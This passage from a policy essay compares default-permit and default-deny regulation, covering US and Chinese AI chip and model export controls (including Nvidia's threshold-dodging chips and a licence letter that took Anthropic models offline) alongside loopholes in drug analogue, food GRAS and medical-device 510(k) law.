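BIS can also remove the doubt by sending the exporter an *"is informed" letter*, in which officials say that the company needs a licence for a particular item, buyer or destination because they see an unacceptable risk. The requirement takes effect without public consultation. It binds only the recipient, so a competitor can keep selling the same thing until it gets a letter too.

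Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received such a letter in August 2022, about six weeks before BIS published a general rule covering the same chips. In May 2025 BIS sent letters that stopped the main suppliers of chip-design software from selling to China, then withdrew the letters within six weeks as part of a trade truce.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the most disruptive letter, which required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cyber Security News's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* identifies the legal basis as a statute on emerging technologies and a section of the regulations on military intelligence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access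 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other AI developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials withdrew the requirement on 30 June. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

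It is also unclear whether the department had the power it used. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when a model answers a foreigner's prompt. If it doesn't, the matter fell outside the regulations, and no catch-all clause in them could apply. Anthropic complied anyway, as most companies would, and the withdrawal left the question unresolved.

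### Article 4 of the EU regulation

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has a narrower catch-all. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses, and the regulation lists the ones that need authorisation. Under Article 4, an exporter also needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for one of three uses:

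- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone has exported from the EU without authorisation.

Article 5 adds surveillance technology that may help a government with internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

In the United States, a company that knows of a prohibited use needs a licence from that moment, whereas under Article 4 an EU company must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. The European exporter therefore gets an official answer in a doubtful case, while the American one has to judge alone or apply for a licence it may not need. But each EU member state runs its own licensing, so one authority may stop a sale that another would allow, even though the authorities exchange information.

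The second use on the Article 4 list also depends on a definition, that of "arms embargo". The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision of certain bodies, but EU leaders announced their embargo on China in a political declaration in 1989. It is therefore open to dispute whether the clause covers unlisted goods for the Chinese military, and this is probably the case exporters would most like settled.

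### Nvidia's chips and the thresholds

On 7 October 2022 BIS set a two-part test for AI chips going to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

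Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its processing score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. The rule applied only to chips that met both, so Nvidia needed to change only one. By November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, with the same processing score but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100, followed in 2023.

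| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 test | Licence for China under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Slower links were inconvenient, but engineers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and described how it had arranged the work to reduce traffic between chips.

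In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from assembling many small, efficient chips instead of a few large ones. Exporters could ship somewhat weaker data-centre chips after notifying BIS, if officials did not object. This milder tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

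Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under 2,400. On a chip of about 814 square millimetres, that gives a density of 2.9, just under 3.2, so the H20 avoided even the milder tier. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia could restore the full 900 gigabytes per second. Neither version of the test measured memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which helps a trained model generate text quickly.

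### Was this evasion or compliance?

Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". There is a good case for that view, because a government that publishes a threshold tells companies what they may sell as well as what they may not, and should expect them to design products accordingly. If BIS had wanted to stop all AI chip exports, it could have set a much lower threshold or required a licence for every chip. Selling weaker chips also earns American companies money they can spend on research, and may leave Chinese rivals with fewer customers.

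Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, rejected this reasoning in December 2023. If a company redesigned a chip around a threshold so that China could still use it for AI, she warned, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Under that approach, a company can rely on the published threshold only until officials notice its product. The warning may deter designs that undermine the rule, but it also removes much of the certainty that a threshold is supposed to provide.

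The compliance argument fits the H20 better than the A800. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced models, but the A800 kept all of the A100's processing power, so Nvidia had exploited a gap in the rules, much as Japan did with the *Ryujo*. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing score. BIS revised its chip rules more than once while the H20 was on sale without lowering the threshold to catch it, which suggests that officials tolerated the chip, at least for a time. The H20's fast memory became a bigger worry as AI companies began using more of their computing power to run models rather than train them.

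In any case, Nvidia broke no rule by selling either chip, whereas anyone who smuggles an H100 into China commits a violation.

### The H20, the H200 and two governments' approval

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20. The chip was still below every published threshold, so the company could not have learned of the requirement from the list. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed course three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume sales. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

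By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has a processing score nearly seven times the H20's. The H200 remained on the control list, but in January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case, subject to security conditions, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The new policy added memory speed to the criteria, covering chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A 25% tariff applied to eligible chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

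The effect of a default-deny rule depends on how often officials approve requests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. Some of the remaining requests may have been pending or withdrawn rather than refused.

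The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but that list restricts defence contracts and does not by itself require an export licence. A buyer on it can therefore still fall into the residual category of another American list.

Few of the approved chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the released records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that a US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong. Deliveries also needed Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the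 first deliveries under these licences, to ByteDance and Tencent in August.

On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200 and H20, to China and had no current plans to resume. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Access to the chips therefore depended on Beijing's approval as well as American rules.

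### A licence requirement for the whole world

The Biden administration tried the opposite default in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favoured places and small orders. Buyers in 18 close partner countries would have had almost unrestricted access, while BIS would have refused nearly all sales to arms-embargoed countries such as China. Most other countries would each have had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total for the years to 2027. A buyer in one of those countries could have obtained roughly 1,700 H100s a year without their counting towards the cap.

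The rule also put the weights of the most powerful proprietary models on the control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

The Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement had a clear advantage against diversion because it would have left no country uncovered. When a requirement applies only to listed countries, smugglers can route chips through an unlisted one, and BIS learns about the route only afterwards. Smugglers could still have lied about the final buyer under the Diffusion Rule.

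The main problem was political. Most governments have no reason to complain about a rule that restricts only listed countries, but a worldwide rule requires its author to rank every country, and this one left Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India outside the top group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

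BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until 19 November 2026, so companies spent 18 months under a regulation that was still formally in effect but that officials had promised not to enforce. Morrison Foerster reports that it was unclear during this time whether the parts of the rule that restated older guidance were still valid. The rescission also removed the entry for model weights. Proprietary weights now seem to fall back into the residual category unless another entry covers them, which makes letters like the one to Anthropic more important.

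In the same November rule, BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. It excluded qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies. BIS had returned to a list of countries, now a longer one. A list offends fewer governments, but officials can only use it against diversion routes they know about.

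### Renting chips instead of buying them

A country list restricts where chips go, but a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in another country over the internet. BIS (2026) described the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the chip controls in this way. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

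"Significant" means a total processing score above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. A data centre in Norway could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese-owned firm without triggering this control, but not 800. The rule combines the scores of data centres that work together as a unified whole, so dividing the chips between two such sites doesn't avoid the control. The control also applies when an operator changes the use of chips it already has.

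Operators may well respond as Nvidia did in 2022, by building just under the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Several truly independent sites, each slightly below 12 million, would apparently comply, though it would be harder to train one large model across them. Whether that is a loophole depends on what BIS wanted to prevent. If it wanted to stop the training of the largest models, small separate sites do limited harm, but they could still run many copies of a finished model.

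### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The Entity List has a similar weakness. BIS traditionally applied it only to the organisations named, so a listed company's new subsidiary was not covered until BIS added it. When BIS listed the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, it had to name dozens of affiliates separately, and it added more over the following year.

In September 2025 BIS replaced this approach with the Affiliates Rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* explains that the restrictions would automatically cover any entity at least 50% owned by one or more listed entities. If one listed company owned 30% of a factory and another owned 25%, the factory would count as listed even though neither controlled it alone. Anthropic's restrictions on unsupported regions use a similar ownership test, but also cover companies that owners from those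 regions control with a smaller stake.

The rule closed one gap but left a smaller one, since an owner could avoid it by reducing its stake to 49%. It also shifted work from BIS to exporters, who could no longer simply search for a customer's name. They had to find out who owned each customer, which can be hard when the owners are private companies abroad.

The Affiliates Rule had been in effect for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Squire Patton Boggs explains that China suspended new export controls on rare earths in exchange. According to Baker McKenzie, the suspension covers affiliates in every country, not only Chinese ones. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

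In December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is not subject to the Entity List merely because of its owner. An exporter may still need a licence because of the item, the destination or the end use, and it cannot sell to the subsidiary if it knows that the goods will go on to the listed parent. Kharon notes that BIS continued to enforce its rules against diversion, shell structures and front companies. In July 2025, the chip-design software supplier Cadence had agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to an alias of a listed Chinese military university.

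Ownership still matters directly under the November 2026 data-centre rule, which depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. That rule can therefore cover a Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company, even though the Affiliates Rule would not cover the subsidiary if it were in force.

### China's draft list of AI technologies

China's government also controls technology exports through a list. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the government would prohibit the export of 14 of these and restrict the other 26. The 14 include the core technology of large models trained on particularly sensitive national data.

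According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a place in the world's top ten for ability. The draft joins these conditions with "or", where the 2022 American chip test used "and", so it is harder to escape the restrictions by changing a single feature. The ranking also moves with the technology, so it won't go out of date as a fixed number does. But a developer can't know in advance whether its model will rank in the top ten, and the answer may depend on who compiles the ranking.

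The draft has a large exemption for technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the threshold, but it ranks in the top ten. It is exempt from the restrictions because DeepSeek has published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so the exemption does not apply to it.

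The draft also excludes access through apps, websites, programming interfaces and online software services. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, and that this exclusion may let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding internationally. A foreigner who sends a prompt to a model in China therefore doesn't cause a controlled export. By contrast, the American letter to Anthropic that June required a licence for that sort of access.

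China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Public consultation on the draft list ended on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. The list is default-permit, though China's Export Control Law of 2020 has a separate catch-all for unlisted items that an exporter knows may endanger national security or help make weapons of mass destruction.

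### Delays, refusals and penalties

The United States refuses few export licence applications outright. In the early 2020s BIS handled roughly 40,000 a year, refused about 2% and returned a little over a tenth without a decision. But officials told Congress that in 2022 applications for China took an average of 77 days, compared with about 43 overall, and that BIS refused or returned more than a quarter of those for China.

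These figures probably understate the effect of the rules, because companies don't apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse. They are also of little use for judging catch-all clauses, because the totals combine listed goods with EAR99 goods and nobody counts the sales that exporters abandoned after noticing a warning sign.

Delay can amount to a refusal if the customer buys elsewhere. An executive order calls for agencies to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though they can pause the deadline while they wait for information. In August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck, and one official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. When too few staff are available to process applications, a default-deny rule becomes stricter even if nobody decided to tighten it.

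Sudden changes can harm companies, as when Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and Anthropic spent 18 days offline. They also make companies wary of relying on the published list. The November 2026 rule gives data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "contestable" assertions about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal, so an operator that thought its rental business was not on the list may find that officials disagree.

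Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, lost a dispute over whether an export rule covered its products. In August 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to certain foreign-made goods bound for Huawei if they were made with American technology or equipment. Seagate could have asked BIS for an opinion before shipping any drives under the new rule. Instead it concluded that the rule did not cover them and shipped more than 7.4 million to Huawei, worth about $1.1 billion, while its two main competitors stopped. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

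## How sellers used gaps and exemptions in drug, food and device law

Makers of new recreational drugs read the list of banned substances and sell something that isn't on it. They rarely ask an agency whether a rule covers their product, as Seagate could have done. Drug, food and medical-device laws use both default-permit and default-deny rules. One advantage they have as evidence over treaties and export rules is that agencies and researchers count some of the results, such as poisonings and recalled implants.

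### One molecule after another

The main American drug law, the Controlled Substances Act, sorts drugs into five lists called schedules. The Act does not cover unlisted substances, so a chemist can avoid it by altering a listed molecule to make a different compound that keeps the effect.

Sellers of "spice", plant material sprayed with a synthetic version of cannabis, switched to a compound the government had not yet listed at least twice in two years. Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) describe the switches in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written on behalf of two convicted sellers. Until 2010, spice usually contained a compound called JWH-018. The government gave advance notice that it would list JWH-018 on 1 March 2011, and by that date the industry had switched to AM-2201, which is the same molecule with a fluorine atom in place of one hydrogen in its tail. When the government was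 about to list AM-2201 in July 2012, sellers moved to XLR-11, which also has the fluorine but has a different group of atoms at the other end. The government listed XLR-11 in May 2013.

Drugs like these are called *new psychoactive substances*. The European Union's drugs agency collects reports of them through an early warning system, and EUDA (2026) describes new ones appearing every year. Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week* (2026) reports that 50 appeared for the first time in 2025, bringing the number under monitoring to 1,050. That total is cumulative, so many of them may no longer be on sale.

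First reports of new psychoactive substances rose from 48 in 2011 to 101 in 2014, then fell to 51 in 2017, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). The European agency thought that national bans and police action in China, where factories make many of the drugs, might explain the fall. Some new drugs may also appear because customers like trying new things, and changing the legal default would not remove that demand.

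### What counts as "substantially similar"

Congress had tried to stop this kind of evasion long before spice. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, or Analogue Act, is a catch-all that covers any "analogue" of a Schedule I or II drug. If an analogue is intended for human consumption, the law treats it as if it were in Schedule I, the category with the heaviest penalties. Most courts require an analogue to pass two tests. First, its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug. Second, it must have a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

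The statute doesn't clearly require both a similar structure and a similar effect. In *United States v. Forbes*, Judge Babcock (1992) pointed out that the House of Representatives' draft had joined the structure test to the rest with "and", but the final text omitted it. If a similar effect alone were enough, coffee would be an analogue.

Babcock's case concerned AET, a 1960s antidepressant that chemical suppliers still sold openly. One chemist from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) testified that AET was substantially similar to two listed hallucinogens because all three belonged to the same chemical family. A second DEA chemist looked at a different part of the molecule and testified that AET was not substantially similar to them. The first chemist conceded that scientists disagreed even about how to measure similarity, and a federal prosecutor had already turned down a case against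 one of the defendants because of the dispute. Babcock ruled that the Act was too vague to apply to AET and dismissed the charges. The DEA listed the drug the next year.

Judge Collins's opinion in *United States v. Galecki* (2023), the spice sellers' appeal, reached the opposite result for XLR-11. The company labelled its product "potpourri" and "not for human consumption", but sold it through smoke shops at more than 90 times the price of real potpourri. Under its telephone script, staff were to end the call if a shop didn't sell pipes. The appeals court upheld the drug convictions, for which the two owners had received 20-year sentences.

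The sellers hardly seem innocent, but the verdict shows how hard it is to predict how the test will be applied. The jury convicted them over XLR-11 and acquitted them over AM-2201, although AM-2201 is chemically much closer to JWH-018. The jury may have acquitted for reasons other than chemistry, but a seller who had studied the two molecules would probably have predicted the opposite verdicts. According to Felman and colleagues, the experts for both sides agreed that no objective scientific standard exists, and the government doesn't publish a list of the substances it regards as analogues.

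The Supreme Court eased the problem in *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw) by requiring prosecutors to prove that the seller knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that make it an analogue. This protects people who sell an analogue unknowingly. Two Oklahoma shopkeepers had offered to let state officers test their incense and to stop selling it until the results came in, but a federal jury convicted them after being told it could infer knowledge of the drug's structure from knowledge of its effect. In *United States v. Makkar*, Gorsuch (2015) reversed the convictions, noting that Tylenol and aspirin treat the same pains but have different chemical structures. He also compared the Analogue Act to a sentencing law's "residual clause", which the Supreme Court had just struck down as too vague, and left open whether the Act was too vague as well.

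Brisson (2020) makes the more practical complaint that prosecuting an American distributor doesn't stop the chemists in China, who watch which substances the United States lists. When Congress passed the Act, most analogues came from makeshift American laboratories, but Chinese manufacturers now make them in bulk.

A list can also name a family of molecules instead of single ones. In 2018 the DEA temporarily listed all "fentanyl-related substances", defined by specified changes to fentanyl's structure, and Congress made the listing permanent in 2025. A chemist can check a molecule against that definition without waiting for a jury. New fentanyl variants became rarer after 2018, but nitazenes, potent opioids with a different structure, spread in the following years. China also banned fentanyl variants as a class in 2019, so these changes can't be attributed to the American definition alone.

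### Britain bans by effect

The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, defines banned substances by their effect instead of their chemical structure. Nobody may produce, import or supply for human consumption any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect" unless it is exempt. The exemptions include alcohol, tobacco, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Drugs already listed under the older Misuse of Drugs Act are also exempt, because that law punishes them more heavily. Possessing a substance covered by the new Act remains legal outside prisons.

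The Psychoactive Substances Act is default-deny for suppliers, and it gives sellers no way to apply for approval. Ministers can add exemptions, but they had added none by November 2018, when the Home Office published the review that Parliament required. The Home Office's *Psychoactive Substances Act Review Framework* had earlier set out the plan for that review, including a search for harmful side effects of the Act.

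Researchers compared the periods before and after the Act, tracing its effects from enforcement to availability, use and harm. They had no comparison group because the ban applied to the whole country at once. Police and trading officers had closed many shops before the ban began, and in December 2016 the government moved the most common synthetic cannabinoids onto the older list. Any before-and-after difference therefore reflects several causes.

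| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new substance in the past year, ages 16 to 59, England and Wales | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17) |
| Same, ages 16 to 24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Adults starting treatment, England | 2,042 (2015/16) | 1,450 (2016/17) |
| Adults in treatment in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |
| Deaths, England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
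| Deaths, Scotland | 125 (year to April 2016) | 304 (year to April 2017) |

The Act's clearest effect was on shops. Within six months, police had counted 31 "head shops" that had closed and 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs. Of 104 British websites selling them, 19 stayed active when the Act took effect, and three of those remained by August 2017. Prices also rose. Crew, a Scottish drugs charity, put the average price of a gram of synthetic cannabinoid at £12, up from £7 three years earlier.

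Much of the remaining trade moved to street dealers, some of whom already sold heroin and crack and now added spice. In Manchester, dealers appeared near the old shops almost as soon as the ban began. The share of users who had last bought from a stranger rose from 2% to 8%, though the later survey also counted buyers of nitrous oxide. Some young people told researchers they had gone back to cannabis now that it cost no more and was no harder to get. The Home Office could not tell how many people switched drugs.

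The fall in use among adults looks real, because it came almost entirely from people who also took other illegal drugs and would have had little reason to hide this one from a survey. The Home Office inferred that higher prices and scarcer supply mattered more than respect for the law. But the survey misses prisoners and homeless people, and the problem persisted or got worse in prisons. The deaths are harder to interpret, because England and Wales had too few for a one-year change to mean much, and the Scottish rise came mainly from etizolam, a sedative people usually took with opioids such as heroin or methadone.

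Parliament had also wanted to stop chemists from getting around each ban by making a new substance. Government laboratories found eight substances new to Britain in 2016/17, the same number as the year before. A Welsh testing project identified 128 kinds of new substance in the year before the ban and 73 in the year after, so the range on sale seems to have shrunk even though new ones kept appearing. Changing the molecule no longer made a drug legal to sell in Britain, but selling a new substance still carried a lighter sentence than selling a drug covered by the older law, and the same molecule might be legal in another country.

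The Home Office's review concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), from a group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, called the review an admission of "extensive failure". The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of 'legal highs' move to streets following head shop closures* (2018) emphasised that the drugs on the street were more expensive and stronger, though potency was rising worldwide. The Act worked much better against sellers with shops than against those who were already breaking the law.

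### Proving that a drug works

Under a ban by effect, prosecutors don't have to argue that a substance's structure is similar to a banned drug's, but they still have to prove its effect. A forensic laboratory first matches the seized sample to a reference sample of a known compound. If government scientists have already tested that compound on cells or receptors, they supply statements and an expert witness. If the compound is new, police must decide whether to commission the tests. Scottish law also requires corroboration, and prosecutions there didn't begin until suitable evidence was ready in May 2017, a year after the Act took effect. In 2017 England and Wales had 215 prosecutions under the Act, compared with about 42,000 under the older one.

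Several people caught selling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, argued that it was exempt as a medicine because hospitals use it for pain. The Court of Appeal ruled that canisters made and sold for recreation are not medicinal products. In another case, in 2018, it rejected the argument that the gas is not psychoactive and said that indirect effects could count. In 2016 the government had treated "poppers" as outside the Act because they act on blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. The ruling put their legal status in doubt, although the text of the Act had not changed.

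The ban seems to have had little effect on nitrous oxide use, which 2.3% of adults reported in both 2013/14 and 2017/18. In November 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the older list by name, which made possession a crime as well.

### Food ingredients that companies clear themselves

American food law has been default-deny for additives since 1958. A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it adds a new substance to food, with one large exemption. A substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (*GRAS*) for its intended use is not legally an additive. Congress made this exemption so that the FDA wouldn't have to spend time approving ingredients such as vinegar and pepper.

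The exemption doesn't specify who decides whether experts agree. According to National Law Review, a company can either decide for itself without telling anyone or send the FDA a notice. The agency answers a notice by saying that it has no questions, that the evidence is insufficient, or that it has stopped evaluating at the company's request. The advantage for industry, according to Haynes Boone (2026), is that companies can bring novel ingredients to market without waiting for approval.

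Nobody knows how many substances companies have added to food without notifying the FDA. Researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts estimated more than a decade ago that there were about 1,000, among roughly 10,000 substances allowed in American food. They also examined 451 notices that companies had chosen to file between 1997 and 2012. In every case, the substance was judged safe by employees of the manufacturer, employees of a consulting firm, or a panel picked by the manufacturer or consulting firm. These assessors had a conflict of interest, though that doesn't show that any of their judgements was wrong.

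Some companies' judgments that an ingredient was "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) were wrong, or at least didn't last. Food companies long treated partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, as GRAS. The FDA withdrew that status in 2015, after federal health officials had estimated that removing the oils could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and 133 went to hospital. The suspected cause was tara flour, a protein ingredient that was new to most American food. The FDA never proved that the flour caused the illnesses, but found in 2024 that it did not meet the GRAS standard. The FDA reviewed the flour only after the illnesses because the exemption had not required an earlier review.

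Defenders of the exemption answer that the same legal standard of safety applies with or without approval, and that a company that gets it wrong is selling an illegal additive. They add that most new ingredients are minor variations on familiar ones, and that requiring approval for each would take staff away from riskier substances. But the exemption covers only ingredients "generally recognised" as safe, and outside experts can hardly have recognised an ingredient as safe if the company keeps its evidence to itself.

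The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), a rule proposed on 11 August, would make notices compulsory. It followed a March 2025 instruction from Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FDA's reasons include companies' poor safety analyses and products that stay on sale after the agency stops evaluating a notice. In 2010, Congress's audit office had described similar gaps in the FDA's information.

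The proposal would not require FDA approval before sale. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026) stresses that companies could sell a substance before filing the notice and while the FDA reviewed it. OpenAI's short-lived registration rule for developers worked the same way. For substances already on the market, Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026) describes a shorter report that would initially omit the safety data. The FDA would learn what is in the food supply, which it doesn't know now, and could then choose which substances to examine.

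The proposed rule has seven exemptions of its own, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), which also reports doubts about whether the FDA has the legal power to require notices. Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) questions the FDA's capacity to run the programme. Public comments close on 9 December 2026. If the FDA then adopts the rule unchanged, companies will have to comply 18 months after it takes effect, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* (2026).

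### Devices that resemble earlier devices

Medical devices have a larger exception, and the FDA itself applies it. A 1976 law puts new devices of unknown risk in the strictest class by default, where the maker needs premarket approval based on evidence that the device is safe and effective. The maker can avoid this by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. This route, called 510(k) after a section of the statute, requires that the new device have the same intended use as the predicate and that any new technology not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

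The 510(k) route was meant partly to let new manufacturers compete fairly with those whose products were on sale before 1976. It became the usual route for devices that needed FDA review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 13,541 510(k) submissions in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, against 217 original applications for premarket approval. About two-thirds of newly listed devices, mostly simple ones, needed neither a 510(k) submission nor premarket approval. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that an FDA review took about 20 hours for a 510(k) submission and 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

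If each device is cleared because it resembles an earlier one, the last in a long chain may have little in common with the first, and nobody need have tested any of them in patients. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, reached the American market in 2005 without a clinical trial. Researchers later traced its ancestry through more than 90 earlier devices, some of which surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. By 2010, when DePuy recalled its ASR hips worldwide, British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. A safety framework that cleared each new AI model because it was only slightly stronger than the last would have the same weakness.

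Diana Zuckerman and two colleagues examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA had judged serious enough to involve a risk of grave harm or death. They found that 80 of the devices, or 71%, had come through 510(k), and 21 through premarket approval. In GAO's count, which covers partly the same years, 510(k) accounted for more than 98% of the submissions on the two routes. Relative to their numbers, 510(k) devices were therefore recalled less often than devices with premarket approval, as one would expect, since premarket approval is for the most dangerous products. Critics often quote the 71% figure, but the better criticism is that 80 devices capable of causing grave harm or death had taken the lighter route.

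The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, recommended in 2011 that the FDA replace 510(k), because comparing a new device with an old one can't establish that the new one is safe if nobody ever established that the old one was. It did not conclude that devices on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA declined to abolish 510(k). Manufacturers argue that medicine improves through small changes, and that a trial for every new catheter tip would delay useful products and cost more than the findings were worth.

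Reform has mostly proceeded one product at a time. In 2016 the FDA began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements and for surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. In 2019 it ordered the last makers of that mesh to stop selling it. In 2023 it published nonbinding draft guidance advising companies to avoid predicates with known safety problems. A device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still legally serve as a predicate.

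### Famous loopholes and missing successes

Under both defaults, sellers focused on whatever the rule let them decide first. Where the law listed banned drugs, they changed the molecule, much as Nvidia built chips just below a threshold and navies built the cruisers the Washington Treaty still allowed. Where the law banned everything outside an exemption, they argued that their product was exempt, claiming that laughing gas was a medicine and a new flour was an ordinary food. Russia made the same kind of argument when it claimed that using a knockout gas was law enforcement under the chemical weapons treaty. The default changed which argument a seller needed, but how long a bad argument lasted depended more on whether an official saw it before the product went on sale.

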